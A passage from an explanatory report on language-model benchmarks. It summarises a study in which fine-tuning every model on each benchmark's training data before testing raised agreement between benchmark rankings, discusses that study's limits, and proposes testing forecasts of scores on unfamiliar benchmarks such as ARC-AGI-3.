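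Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove such differences. They took 61 open models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that each had at least 1,000 training examples. The experiment had four steps:

1. Test every model on every benchmark as it is.
2. Train a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training examples, which makes 1,464 trained models.
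3. Try three learning rates (how much the model changes at each training step) and keep the version that does best on a separate set of questions.
4. Test each copy on the benchmark it trained for, and compare how the benchmarks rank the models.

Average agreement between benchmarks, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after training. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

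| Benchmarks compared | Tau before training | Tau after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two maths tests with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Maths tests with common-sense tests | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Language tests with science tests | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) with all others | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Before training, results on the two maths tests agreed less with each other than with results on tests of common sense. Afterwards, they agreed more with each other. Unequal preparation may therefore partly explain why subject was such a poor guide in the BenchPress tests.

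After the extra training, one principal component explained 86% of the variance in the scores, or 93% within a single model family. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra factors in ordinary score matrices may partly reflect how much each model trained on tasks like those in the test. They also found that a base model's error at predicting ordinary text before the extra training predicted its benchmark performance afterwards well. Much of the agreement among scores therefore seems to come from something the models had before the extra training.

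However, training examples teach a model the expected answer format as well as the subject, so some of the improvement may come from removing formatting failures. The choice of benchmarks probably also helped. Zhang and colleagues excluded six for unusual behaviour during training, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. They also left out most tests that require written answers, so the result applies mainly to multiple-choice tests.

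The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes agreement between benchmarks easier. Results could differ for the largest models, or for agents that work over many steps. Even after the models received identical training, two benchmarks ranked about 12% of model pairs differently, so unequal preparation can't explain every disagreement.

The experiment also measures agreement between known results rather than forecasting hidden scores. It is most relevant to a company choosing a model to train for its own task. Someone who wants to use a model as it is still has to forecast the effects of unequal preparation, and a new benchmark may have no training examples for removing them.

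### Benchmarks designed to be unfamiliar

The clearest test would be to record forecasts of scores on a benchmark designed to be unlike earlier ones, then run the models. ARC-AGI-3 would be a good candidate because it uses interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. None of the studies above ran such a test. A brief search of research papers found no forecasts of ARC-AGI-3 scores that were based on other benchmarks and made before the results came out, though such forecasts may exist elsewhere.

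Evidence is mixed on how well other benchmarks predict scores on earlier ARC benchmarks. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the ten probes that minimised percentage error, the selection included both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They explain that no other benchmark is a good substitute for these tests, and that low scores on them make percentage errors large. In the data from Shi and colleagues, however, ARC-AGI-2 ranked models fairly similarly to one of the 12 most distinct benchmarks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in absolute size. But this correlation could be measured only after models had taken ARC-AGI-2, and by then developers had also had time to prepare for it.

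A future comparison should check separately whether the forecasts get the overall level of the scores right and whether they put the models in the right order. If three models score 3%, 4% and 5%, the forecasts can all be within 2 points of the actual scores and still put the models in reverse order.
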